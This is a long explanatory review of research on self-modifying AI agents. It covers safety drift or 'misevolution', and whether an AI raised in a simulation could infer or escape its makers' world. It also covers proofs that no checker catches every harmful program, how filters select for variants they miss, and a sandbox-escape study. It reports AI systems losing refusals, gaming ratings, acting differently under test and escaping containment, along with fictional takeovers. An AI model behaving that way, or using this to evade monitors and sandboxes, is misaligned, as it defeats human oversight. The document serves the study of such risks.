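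The researchers kept control of the tasks and the scoring. They let the system rewrite its rule for choosing parents only in preliminary experiments. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 successor, goes further in one respect by evolving a reviewer alongside the coding agent. The reviewer gives feedback before the full test, which still provides an outside check. Without that check, the coder and reviewer could evolve together towards work that satisfies only the reviewer.

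| System | What it can edit | What judges an edit | Who can change the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | All its software | A proof | The machine, if it proves that the change helps |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tools, prompts and routines | Coding tests | Researchers |
| Hyperagents | The same, plus the editing procedure | Tests in several fields | Researchers |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The coder and the reviewer | The reviewer, then coding tests | Evolution changes the reviewer; researchers control the tests |

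### How safety behaviour drifted

When a program's changes are judged only by task performance, its other behaviour can change unnoticed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested how updating their weights, memory, tools or workflow affected agents' safety. It calls harmful, unintended changes "misevolution".

When models updated their weights by training on tasks they had generated themselves, every model examined became less safe by the tests used. In one case, safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. After training itself, a computer-using agent carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and no longer avoided phishing websites.

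Memory and workflow changed behaviour without any change to the weights. In the memory test, a coding agent summarised strategies from its past work over three rounds and then received those summaries when it faced new requests. In the workflow test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps of a coding system to improve its score on ordinary programming problems. Both systems then received requests for harmful code:

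| What changed | Refused, before | Refused, after | Harmful code produced, before | Harmful code produced, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The memory agent's refusals fell by 45 points, but harmful output rose by only 20. After the change, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases.

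The new workflow made three attempts at each request and picked the best. This could reduce refusals without making any single attempt less safe. If each attempt independently had a 36.3 percent chance of refusal, and the system always preferred an answer to a refusal, it would refuse only when all three attempts did, which is 4.8 percent of the time (0.363³). This is close to the observed 5.6 percent. Attempts at the same request are probably not independent, so the match may be partly luck. Shao and colleagues did find that the selection step preferred more detailed answers, for example choosing a working piece of malicious code over a harmless simulation.

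Memory could also cause sudden changes in behaviour. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its unsafe behaviour rose sharply.

In a related test, the researchers wrote 40 sets of memories in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. One medical agent with such memories reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. Across seven models, agents followed the shortcut against someone's interests in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the test doesn't measure how often agents learn such bad lessons.

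The evidence of drift from tools is weaker. Agents that created a tool for one task and reused it in a second task with a security risk behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average. There was no comparison with agents that wrote a new tool for the second task, so the figure may mostly reflect how often these models write insecure code. Even the best model rejected outside software with hidden malicious code only 7.3 percent of the time. An instruction to check the software's safety before adopting it raised that rate to 69 percent.

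Simple instructions also helped with memory. When the researchers told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, still far below the original 99.4 percent.

### Whether the drift holds up in later tests

Later studies found similar drift. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), three models from different families trained themselves for 500 steps with two methods. Their refusal rates fell by about 25 points, to between 70 and 75 percent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that agents in simulated homes and on the web became less safe early on and did not recover, even though their memories came only from harmless tasks.

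*SEABench* (2026) compared evolved agents with agents that had not evolved. The evolved agents had 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts, or 32 percent, and the others had 833, or 24 percent. The benchmark deliberately puts agents under pressure, so neither rate indicates how often agents fail in ordinary use.

Agents that update themselves probably refuse less because ordinary tasks don't reward refusing. Avida's programs lost abilities that their environment stopped rewarding, and an agent that updates itself only on harmless tasks is likewise not rewarded for staying careful about harmful ones. This explanation applies best to agents that change their weights. A memory can also weaken refusals just by filling the prompt with examples of completed work. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving an agent equally long notes on an unrelated subject and checking whether its refusals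 fall as much.

### Has anyone shown recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement means that the gains from one round make the system better at producing gains in the next. It does not require one program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that I. J. Good's 1965 proposal of the idea was about machines helping to design better successors, which could also happen in a research organisation made up of people and many AI systems.

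The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they make later ones. It finds no proof yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The hyperagents researchers say the same about their own results.

Rising scores alone do not show that a program is getting better at improving itself, because scores on SWE-bench also rose when the original agent made every edit, though those gains soon tapered off. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) mainly criticizes the field for treating a better product as evidence of a better process. The hyperagent transfer test is more convincing because it measured the editor separately from the agent being edited. To show acceleration, researchers would also have to find that each generation of editors produces larger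 gains than the last with the same resources, on tasks where scores have room to rise.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI already speeds up AI research when people direct the work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

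The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning.

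METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 percent without AI. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

This self-improvement differs from the Darwin Gödel Machine's because AI helps to change the models themselves, including their weights, which the coding agents could not modify. But people still direct the research, and they can change both the tests and the goals.

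METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes that progress on tasks with clear answers carries over to tasks without them, such as deciding which research to pursue. Much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it cannot show whether that assumption is right.

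## Could an agent raised in a simulation work out what lies outside?

An agent could work out some things about the outside, but only as much as the information reaching it allows. If no information about its makers' physics shaped its world or entered it later, the agent could not learn that physics, however long it thought. Few proposals for raising minds in simulations exclude all such information. A language model has some from the start, because its training text describes the outside world in detail.

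Nobody has raised a mind of human ability inside a simulation, so the discussion relies on thought experiments. Two of the best known are short stories.

### Simulated minds in fiction

Stanisław Lem's *Non Serviam* (1971) is written as a review of an imaginary book by a Professor Dobb, who studies "personoids" living inside a computer. Their world consists of mathematics, with no physical space, and the programmer sets its number of dimensions by choosing the axioms.

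Each personoid starts with a few words and a grammar. Letting the personoids invent their own language would take twelve years even at full speed, and people would then struggle to understand it. Codebreakers normally work on messages between people who live in the same world as they do, but Dobb and the personoids share no such world.

The personoids then ask where they came from and whether a conscious creator made their world. One of them rejects Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, and concludes that they would owe a creator no service even if one existed. (The title is Latin for "I will not serve".) They do not learn from this reasoning that their creator is a professor with a computer.

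In Egan's story *Crystal Nights* (2008), Daniel Cliff, a billionaire with an extraordinarily fast processor, breeds crab-like beings called Phites in a simulated world. He erases the unpromising ones and starves the others until they develop language. Then he makes them immortal, stops them from having children because the processor has no more room, and uses software called the Thought Police to steer their culture.

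Cliff begins to lose control when the Phites improve their own brains and adopt a new language. After six months, his linguists still cannot translate it, even though they can inspect every brain that uses it. Soon afterwards a Phite called Primo, who has built a computer, jokes to friends that such a machine might one day contain a whole world. Cliff visits Primo and proves who he is by starting and stopping the rain.

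Cliff also gives the Phites a laboratory. On their moon, they find the controls for a real vacuum chamber containing lasers, microscope tips and samples of the stable chemical elements. The Phites think millions of times faster than people, and by that evening they know about as much particle physics as humanity does. They then create a small universe and escape into it, taking Cliff's processors with them.

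Primo guessed from inside the simulation that a computer could contain a world, but the Phites learned everything they knew about real physics through the laboratory. The story therefore works better as a warning about giving instruments to fast minds than as evidence that such minds could learn about real physics without them.

### A civilisation that decodes a few images

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humanity inside the simulation. In the story, people are more intelligent than in our world, and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One day stars begin to brighten or dim, one about every second, each by a factor of exactly 256. Over about seven weeks, people record 4,194,304 of these changes, each worth one bit. They make sense of them as follows:

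1. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are very similar, so nobody has compressed the message.
2. The pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits, or 512 groups, which suggests a grid 512 groups wide.
3. Groups differ less from their neighbours in one direction than in the other, so the grid is not an ordinary flat picture.
4. After years of work, two theories remain. Either the grid shows objects in a space with five dimensions, split into three of one kind and two of another, or it encodes a cellular automaton.
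5. Ten years after the first grid, a second one starts to arrive. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and none of the leading automaton theories.

By the fifth grid, physicists can predict almost exactly what they will see. People eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation and that its makers are not very bright. The people pretend to be stupid too, talk the makers into giving them internet access, and take over. This takes half a billion years in the people's time and three days in the makers' time, so the people are about 60 billion times faster.

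Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory. The frames could not favour relativity, because its prediction for an apple differs from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can show. A reasoner could reach relativity this early only by searching through simple mathematical theories and keeping those that fit.

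Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what an agent can learn from evidence. On average, one more bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it provides no information about a quantity it is not correlated with. But he argues that this limit is far beyond anything people achieve.

But the makers in his story were sending pictures of their own world, so every grid carried information about the outside. Extra thinking could not replace that information. The choice between the two theories remained open through years of analysis, until 128 new bits settled it.

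### The limit on what an agent can know

Let W be the outside world, X everything that crosses the boundary into the simulation, and A what the agent knows. Then

I(W;A) ≤ I(W;X).

Here I measures shared information, the average number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This result, called the data processing inequality, holds because the outside world can affect the agent only through X. The agent can rearrange or discard what it receives, but it cannot add information about W by thinking.

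Suppose the makers can set gravity in the simulated world to any of eight strengths, and that, as far as the agent knows, their own gravity is equally likely to match each one. An agent that measures the strength learns three bits about its own world. What it learns about the outside depends on how the makers chose:

| How the makers set gravity | Information about their own gravity |
|---|---|
| They copied their own | 3 bits |
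| They rolled a fair eight-sided die | 0 bits |
| They tossed a coin to decide between copying and rolling | about 0.8 bits |

The agent makes the same measurement in every case, and no amount of intelligence would get more out of it.

The inequality has no term for speed or intelligence, so a faster or cleverer agent can get closer to the limit, as Yudkowsky's civilisation did, but cannot pass it.

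An agent could still form correct beliefs about the outside world despite this limit. The limit restricts how many bits the agent can learn, however important they are, and one bit could be enough to learn that somebody is watching. It also doesn't restrict sensible expectations that the agent has without learning anything. For example, an agent that expects simple laws to be more common than complicated ones may guess correctly that the outside world has simple laws too.

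### What crosses the boundary

X has to include everything about the simulation that could have been different if the outside world had been different, and messages are only a small part of this.

An agent could first look for clues in the design of its world. Makers who live in three dimensions are more likely to build a three-dimensional world and fill it with things that resemble plants and animals. Arbitrary constants can also be clues. If the world is exactly 65,536 units wide, which is 2 to the 16th power, the makers' computers probably use binary.

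Errors in a simulation can reveal things its makers didn't choose to include. Rounding errors may show how many digits the hardware stores, and a bug may expose another program's memory. But a change in the computer's speed is usually undetectable from inside. If the whole simulation runs at half speed, its inhabitants also think at half speed, so a falling apple seems to take as long as before. The organisms in Network Tierra could detect such changes only because each machine's report included its speed.

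Every intervention also carries information into the simulation. When Cliff ended births among the Phites, the ordinary biology of their world could not explain the change. His erasures carried information too, because the surviving Phites had traits he liked. Makers who restart a simulation until they like the result also reveal their preferences to it, even if they never send a message. If they keep one candidate out of 1,024 and delete the rest, their choice can transmit up to 10 bits about what they want.

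Any knowledge, instincts or trained weights that the agent's makers give it at the start are also part of X, even if nothing else ever enters the simulation.

### A random grid and a page of text

The Game of Life, John Conway's cellular automaton, is about as close to a sealed world as a programmer can easily get. Each square on its grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live square survives if two or three neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes alive if exactly three are. People have built working computers out of patterns in the grid, so an enormous grid could in principle contain an intelligent agent.

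If the makers of a simulation set each square of a 1,024 by 1,024 grid by tossing a coin, the starting pattern contains about a million bits. None of them are about the world outside, because the coins would have been equally random in a world with different physics or history. Everything that happens afterwards in the grid follows from the starting pattern and the rule for updating the squares.

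This leaves the design. A rule of this type specifies, for each number of live neighbours from zero to eight, whether a live square survives and whether a dead one comes alive, which makes 18 yes-or-no choices, or 18 bits. If the makers also picked the grid's size from 1,024 options, that adds 10 more. Describing the square grid and its two kinds of square takes further bits, but a complete program for the Game of Life fits in about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits. Hardly any of those bits depend on the makers' chemistry or gravity.

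Suppose an agent receives one page of English, with 500 words or about 3,000 characters. The page takes up 24,000 bits on a computer, but much of the text is predictable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English contains roughly one bit of information per letter, so an agent that already knows English gets around 3,000 bits from the page.

| | Random Game of Life world | One page of English |
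|---|---|---|
| Bits supplied | about 1 million | 24,000 |
| Most it could reveal about the outside | 28 bits for the rule and size, or about 1,600 for the whole program | about 3,000 bits for an agent that knows English |
| What the information concerns | which program the makers chose | people, objects, events and language |

The two limits differ by only a factor of two on the most generous count. The larger difference is in what the information is about. A sentence about a woman who takes a painkiller and drives to collect her daughter from school implies bodies, pain, medicine, vehicles, children and institutions. An inhabitant of the grid could know the grid's rule perfectly and have no reason to suspect that any of these exist.

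An agent that did not know English would find the page less predictable, so in theory it could learn more from it. But it would face Lem's translation problem in reverse, with one page to work from and no shared world. The limit is the most an agent could learn, and possibly no agent could learn that much.

If the simulation's makers generate its coin tosses with a formula that starts from the computer's clock, a clever enough inhabitant might work out the formula and its starting value, and so learn when the run began.

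### The leakproof condition

Chalmers (2010), in *The singularity*, suggests creating the first human-level and more capable AI systems in virtual worlds, so that people can check whether they are benign before giving them any access to ours. He calls the singularity "leakproof" if nothing would get out of the virtual world. He had presented the idea at a conference the previous October (Wood, 2009, *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*).

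He then argues that this is impossible, or at least pointless, because observing the simulation already lets information out. What people observe can influence their decision about whether to release the system. If an AI far more intelligent than humans understands human psychology, it can behave in whatever way will persuade its observers to let it out. Having read human texts would be enough for it to do this without talking to them.

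So the makers must also keep information from getting in. They would have to avoid communicating with the system, give it no information about people, and remove as many quirks and signs of design as they could. In the terms used above, they would try to bring I(W;X) close to zero.

Chalmers thinks even this is unattainable for a superintelligence, which "almost certainly will" escape if it wants to. The information limit alone doesn't support that conclusion, because an agent that knows almost nothing about its makers could not work out how to persuade them in particular. But it might not have to, since Chalmers points out that an AI could act on the mere possibility that it has designers. It could behave well at all times in case someone is watching, which requires no facts about them. Keeping an agent ignorant therefore makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. Chalmers still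 recommends virtual worlds for early systems, as safer than giving them physical bodies.

Sealing the world makes its inhabitants less useful. If they know nothing about human biology, a medicine that works on them will probably not work on us. Mathematics is the main exception, because a proof is valid in any world.

One online proposal for containing AI uses this. It describes a simulated world of humans and orcs with too little natural food. Pebbles marked with numbers wash up from the sea, and when the inhabitants arrange some into a correct factorisation, such as 2 × 3 = 6, those pebbles crack open to reveal food. The numbers get longer over time. After a million simulated years, the makers search the records for a fast method of factorising.

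Even these pebbles tell the inhabitants something about the outside. Nothing else in such a world would make food depend on factorising, so they could infer that somebody wants factors. The proposal's author later suggested deleting everything except one automatically checked answer. That would greatly restrict what gets out, but the inhabitants would still know about the pebbles.

### Raising and testing AI in a virtual world

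Jake Cannell, a writer on AI, proposed a world that would deliberately reveal much more about what lies outside it. He suggested raising a community of AI systems in a sandboxed virtual universe with no access to anything outside it, where they would think like humans and believe they were human. They would not try to escape because they would not believe there was anything to escape from. The makers could eventually release the most ethical ones.

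Cannell considered several ways to maintain the belief. The makers could build a consistent world and influence it only subtly, through dreams or by occasionally controlling a character. They could instead play a god who openly performs miracles and gives moral commands. They could also alter the world's history and science so that brains seem more powerful and computers weaker, which would delay the inhabitants' invention of AI. He acknowledged that too many changes would make the systems less useful for developing real technology.

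The leakproof trade-off applies here too. If a simulated world is modelled on Earth, what its inhabitants learn about their own bodies, languages and politics is also information about ours. The makers' safety then depends on hiding one fact, that an outside world exists. An agent that discovered this could reinterpret what it already knew as information about humans, rather than having to learn about them from scratch.

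A virtual world is useful for testing AI because researchers can observe a system in many situations, including emergencies that would be dangerous to stage in reality, and the system cannot physically harm anyone. Chalmers adds that if a system turns out badly, its makers can leave it isolated or slow it down. They may not be entitled to switch off the virtual world, because he writes that this would be a form of genocide if its inhabitants are conscious.

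Even if an agent behaves well in a sealed simulation, it cannot show how it would treat humans if it has never heard of them. Cannell's agents could show how they treat people they regard as their own kind, but on release they would learn that they are not human and that their makers had deceived them. The makers could test the agents' reaction only by telling them before release, and the simulation would then no longer be sealed.

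Repeated testing may also favour agents that behave differently when observed, if the makers keep choosing whichever agents look best. This happened with the digital organisms that played dead, even though they knew nothing about their makers.

### Does a consistent world hide its makers' physics?

According to the pebble proposal, a consistent simulated world reveals nothing about the physics outside it. If Newton's laws explained every experiment perfectly, the inhabitants might suspect that somebody built their world, but they couldn't tell whether the real world had relativity, quantum mechanics, or extra forces of any strength. A superintelligence might list all of these possibilities, but it would have no evidence for choosing among them.

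Another participant replied that the inhabitants would also know that the outside world can produce intelligent beings who can build computers and who chose to simulate Newton's laws. The author agreed that this undermined much of the argument, because some laws of physics might never produce intelligent life and the inhabitants could rule those out. This left the weaker claim that many different kinds of physics would still fit the evidence.

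Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss a different proposal in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say AI researchers have told them that developers should train an AI in a small simulation, release it into a larger one, and repeat this several times. When the AI reached the real world, it might suspect that it was in another simulation and hesitate to seize power.

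They reply that the AI would notice the difference. Reality is vast and detailed, and contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. It also offers a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist: simple physical laws led to the evolution of primates who build computers. In a video game, the AI is an addition that the game's own laws could not have produced. Other people's reactions would also be hard to fake. If a superintelligent AI makes a trade on the stock market and a billion trades by human minds follow over the next day, the developers could not easily imitate the result.

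The argument from origins works well against most simulations that people would have the resources to run. Chalmers notes that running the minds separately from the simulated physics, as current virtual worlds do, takes fewer resources. Inhabitants who looked inside their own heads would not find what does their thinking, and would probably conclude that mind and matter are separate. The Phites' brains were part of their world, but they still found it hard to arrive at a theory of evolution. They had no fossils and few other species, and Cliff had to conceal constant meddling.

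But some simulations would also look real by the same test. An agent that evolved inside an enormous Game of Life grid would find simple laws, a natural explanation of its own origin, and plenty of material for building computers. People can't build a grid that large because it would take too much computing power.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because discovering that a world is artificial is different from discovering the physics of its makers' world. A character in a crude video game might find strong evidence that somebody built its world and still not know how strong gravity is outside. An AI released into reality, by contrast, can measure gravity directly.

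| Claim | What it assumes about the agent's inputs | What it assumes about computing power |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed world leaves its makers' physics unknown | Nothing that depends on that physics reaches the agent through design, errors, interventions or its starting state | The agent's power doesn't matter |
| An AI can tell reality from the simulations it has known | It can observe reality in detail and compare | The AI can analyse what it sees, and the makers cannot afford an equally convincing simulation |

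Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's lingering doubt would not protect people. The AI might think it slightly possible that someone outside the universe is watching, but it would have no reason to believe that the watcher wants it to be kind to humans. They compare the situation to Pascal's wager, which their AI dismisses much as Lem's personoid does. This part of their argument also assumes that the AI's own goals give it something to gain from harming people and no reason to refrain.

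### Why language models fall outside the leakproof case

Developers train leading language models on trillions of words. A single trillion would fill two billion pages like the one in the example, although much of the text is repetitive. The training text is part of X, and the model's weights retain much of its content even if the simulation is closed.

A language-model agent has read its makers' physics textbooks, so it does not have to infer their physics. It has also read about computers, AI companies and safety tests, and very probably about Pascal's wager and these thought experiments. In a closed town or on a Sugarscape grid, it can therefore recognise its surroundings as a familiar kind of experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach accordingly.

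Filtering the training data would do little to keep an agent from working out what lies outside. If developers removed every document about simulations and AI testing, the rest would still describe humans who build machines, keep secrets and run experiments. Chalmers's condition requires that the agent have no access to information about people, but almost all human writing contains some.

To meet the condition, researchers would have to start with an untrained network and let it learn only from the simulated world, intervening as little as possible. Avida's organisms and the agents that evolved to fetch food from a simulated beach come much closer to this than any language model, though people designed their worlds and they are far too simple to wonder whether someone made them. A more intelligent agent raised this way could not answer a question in English, and teaching it English would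 give it information from outside the simulation.

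## Can an evolving population be contained?

Containment works well for programs whose code cannot run outside their enclosure, which is how Thomas Ray confined the organisms in Tierra. It works less well for language-model agents, because ordinary computers can run the code they write and people may act on their messages. Confining these agents relies partly on filters that catch bad behaviour, and the variants a filter misses tend to spread through an evolving population.

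### How Ray confined his organisms

Before using a virtual machine, Ray planned to evolve programs directly in the memory of an isolated personal computer, as Levy (1992) recounts in *Artificial life*. He would label the computer "containment facility" and fit metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. But someone could still have moved the programs to another machine, through negligence or sabotage. A year earlier, in November 1988, a student's worm had spread across the internet even though it could not evolve. Levy compares the programs that might have escaped from Ray's computer to insects immune to the pesticide DDT, because natural selection would favour those that were hardest to eradicate.

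Two artificial-life researchers at Los Alamos, Langton and Farmer, suggested that Ray simulate an imaginary computer and evolve programs in a language that only this computer could run. The programs would do nothing outside the simulation.

Ray later called the danger of evolving viruses the most urgent reason for using a virtual machine. He also admitted that the danger might never arise, because real machine code rarely survives mutation. Ray needed a language that tolerated mutation better anyway, so containment took little extra work.

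The network version needed more protection because its organisms moved between real computers. Ray's *Containment* (1995) explains that the simulation software handled all communication and did not evolve. According to the *Network Tierra FAQ*, this software also could not spread by itself, so people had to download and install it. Organisms could not access a computer's disk or memory outside Tierra's block. If an organism specified a network address to move to, the software substituted the closest address that belonged to a participating machine.

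Ray also planned hard limits on how much each organism could send. If traffic was still too heavy, he proposed charging organisms for network access so that they would evolve to use less of it. Sun Microsystems hired Tsutomu Shimomura, a security expert who had helped catch the hacker Kevin Mitnick, to review the design. Nobody in the discussions with Shimomura thought the organisms could realistically escape. The participants worried more that people might flood the network with organisms that did computing for them, or use the speed reports to work out when someone was at a machine.

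### Which of Ray's assumptions still hold

Ray compared Tierra to email. He argued that the people who write emails are beyond anyone's control and sometimes malicious, but their messages do no harm on the network because they are only data. This was too optimistic even about email. Within a few years, worms were spreading as attachments, and fraudsters have long used email to deceive people. The mail software worked as intended, but recipients and their computers acted on the messages.

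Ray's design rested on several assumptions, and most of them fail for agents that write ordinary code and talk to people:

| Assumption | Network Tierra | Agents that write code and talk to people |
|---|---|---|
| The programs' code runs only inside the enclosure | True | False, because they write in languages that most computers can run |
| Changes to ordinary code nearly always break it | True of random mutations | False, because a language model can make changes that work |
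| The boundary software has no flaw that a program could use | Probably true | Uncertain, because an agent can search for flaws |
| Messages are harmless to whoever receives them | True, because only other copies of Tierra received them | False, because people and other agents may do what a message asks |
| People keep the enclosure closed | Mostly true | Often false, because people connect agents to outside services to make them useful |
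| Someone can switch off every machine | True | Usually true, but not guaranteed |

The second assumption provided a backup, because mutation would soon have broken a Tierran organism even if it had started running on a real processor. Agents that rewrite their own code don't have this weakness. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, about half of the modified agents could still edit code, which was enough for the lineage to continue.

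Ray's design kept every organism inside the virtual machines, but the requests the organisms sent still congested other people's networks in 1997.

Ray was willing to let organisms that became useful products run outside the virtual machine. He suggested that developers could "neuter" them so they could not reproduce, stop them from mutating, and then perhaps translate them into code that ran directly on customers' computers. A program that cannot copy itself or change cannot evolve, so there is less reason to contain it.

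### Why no test can recognise every dangerous program

If an enclosure cannot hold every program, its operators could inspect programs and release only the safe ones. However, computer scientists have proved that no inspection method can correctly judge every program's safety.

Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, proved that no procedure can always decide correctly whether a program is a virus. His short proof, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), supposes that such a procedure, D, exists. An attacker could then write a program that runs D on itself and spreads only if D's answer is "not a virus". If D's answer is "virus", the program does not spread, so D is wrong. If D's answer is "not a virus", the program spreads, so D is wrong again.

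Cohen extended the argument to viruses that change. A virus can insert meaningless statements between its working instructions every time it copies itself, so that no two copies look alike. Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no procedure can always decide whether two such versions are equivalent. Watching what a program does, instead of reading its code, does not solve the problem either. A compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, may legitimately produce a new version of itself, and that makes it a virus by Cohen's definition.

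Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the same kind of reasoning to harm in general. They start from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this for every program. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose a checker can always decide whether running a program on a given input will harm people.
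2. Take any program T and any input I. Nobody needs to know whether T stops.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, once T has stopped, does something harmful.
4. The new program causes harm if T stops, and causes none if T runs forever.
5. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Since no procedure can do that for every T, the checker cannot exist.

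Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more intelligent than any human, by assuming that such a machine could run any program on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the machine would then require checking every program, which is impossible.

### What the proofs leave possible

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied within weeks. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that the theorem does not prevent engineers from proving things about particular programs, which is what they need to do. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable. Developers could also design an AI not to run arbitrary programs, which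 would make the extra assumption false.

Alfonseca and colleagues had considered this. They write that formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification, works only for very restricted programs and inputs. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be so restricted.

One of their examples now supports the reply. They illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", tiny programs that do as much as possible before stopping, and note that about 40 candidates with five internal states remained unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though no general method exists for such problems.

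Containment also does not require predicting what a program will do. Alfonseca and colleagues count a machine as containable only if a control strategy blocks its actions when they would do harm and allows them otherwise. Their theorem rules out a strategy that always does both. A strategy can still block every harmful action if it may also block harmless ones, and the simplest such strategy blocks everything. Ray never had to predict what a Tierran organism would do, because the virtual machine denied all of them access to the disk. Trusting that arrangement requires verifying the virtual machine, which is one fixed program.

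Coding agents make containment harder because their purpose is to write and run new programs, so a developer who forbids arbitrary programs loses most of their usefulness. Researchers can still prove that the enclosure has certain properties, and CSER mentions that an operating system has been verified in this way. But a proof covers only the properties that were specified. For example, it might guarantee that an agent can send only text, but it would not stop that text from persuading someone to do something harmful.

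Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless", and that antivirus software is useful even though it makes mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues expect approximate checks to have, at best, a small but nonzero error rate. That may be acceptable for a single program, but errors can accumulate when programs reproduce.

### How a filter selects for what it misses

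Suppose a population contains a billion copies of a program, and one in a million carries a variation that a filter always misses. In each round, the filter removes 99.9 percent of the other copies, and the survivors then multiply until there are about a billion again.

| | Ordinary copies | Variant copies | Variant compared with ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 billion | 1,000 | 1 to 1 million |
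| After round 1 | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| After round 2 | about 1 million | about 1 million | equal |
| After round 3 | 500,000 | 500 million | 1,000 to 1 |

In general, if the variant starts at a fraction f of the ordinary copies and an ordinary copy survives the filter with probability s, then after n rounds the ratio of variant to ordinary copies is

f/sⁿ.

Here f is one in a million and s is one in a thousand, so the ratio reaches 1 after two rounds. The variant takes over more slowly if the filter removes fewer ordinary copies. The ratio would take six rounds to reach 1 if the filter removed 90 percent of them each round, and about twenty if it removed half.

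This result depends on three assumptions about the variant. It must exist, its offspring must inherit the variation, and the variation must cost nothing.

A small population may contain no variant that evades the filter. If one copy in a million is such a variant, a population of 1,000 has only about a 0.1 percent chance of containing one. People can therefore do a lot to contain a population by filtering early and limiting how often programs reproduce, because fewer copies mean fewer chances for such a mutation.

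One in a thousand ordinary copies also survives each round by luck, but its offspring are no more likely to survive the next. Random mistakes by the filter therefore don't make the population more resistant. If the filter keeps making the same mistake, the copies that get through pass on the trait that let them through, and resistance spreads.

The assumption about how evasion affects reproduction matters less when the filter is strict. If the variant leaves half as many offspring as an ordinary copy, it still leads by 125 to one after three rounds. Its cumulative disadvantage over those rounds would have to exceed 99.9 percent to cancel the advantage of evading the filter. Against a filter that removes only 10 percent of ordinary copies, a variant that leaves 20 percent fewer offspring would decline relative to ordinary copies.

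Adding a second filter helps less than multiplying the two evasion rates would suggest. If one copy in a million evades each filter, and the two variations are independent, only one in a trillion evades both. But a copy that evades one filter is a thousand times more likely to survive than an ordinary copy. If enough of these copies survive to keep reproducing, they can take over the population, and one in a million of them will then evade the other filter too. Avida's programs evolved the difficult operation EQU through a similar series of rewarded steps.

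In 1984, Cohen wrote that a virus that was harder to detect would be more likely to survive, and that an attacker who knew a detector's threshold could stay below it. He recommended using a variety of defences so that no single virus could get past all of them. In Avida, a filter did select for organisms that "played dead", and Ofria stopped them only by changing what he measured.

### What recent sandbox tests found

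Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tests what the company's models do when they can get out of the sandbox. The researchers gave the models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and put something outside that would help them finish. The models did not need to leave to complete the task, and nobody had given them permission to leave.

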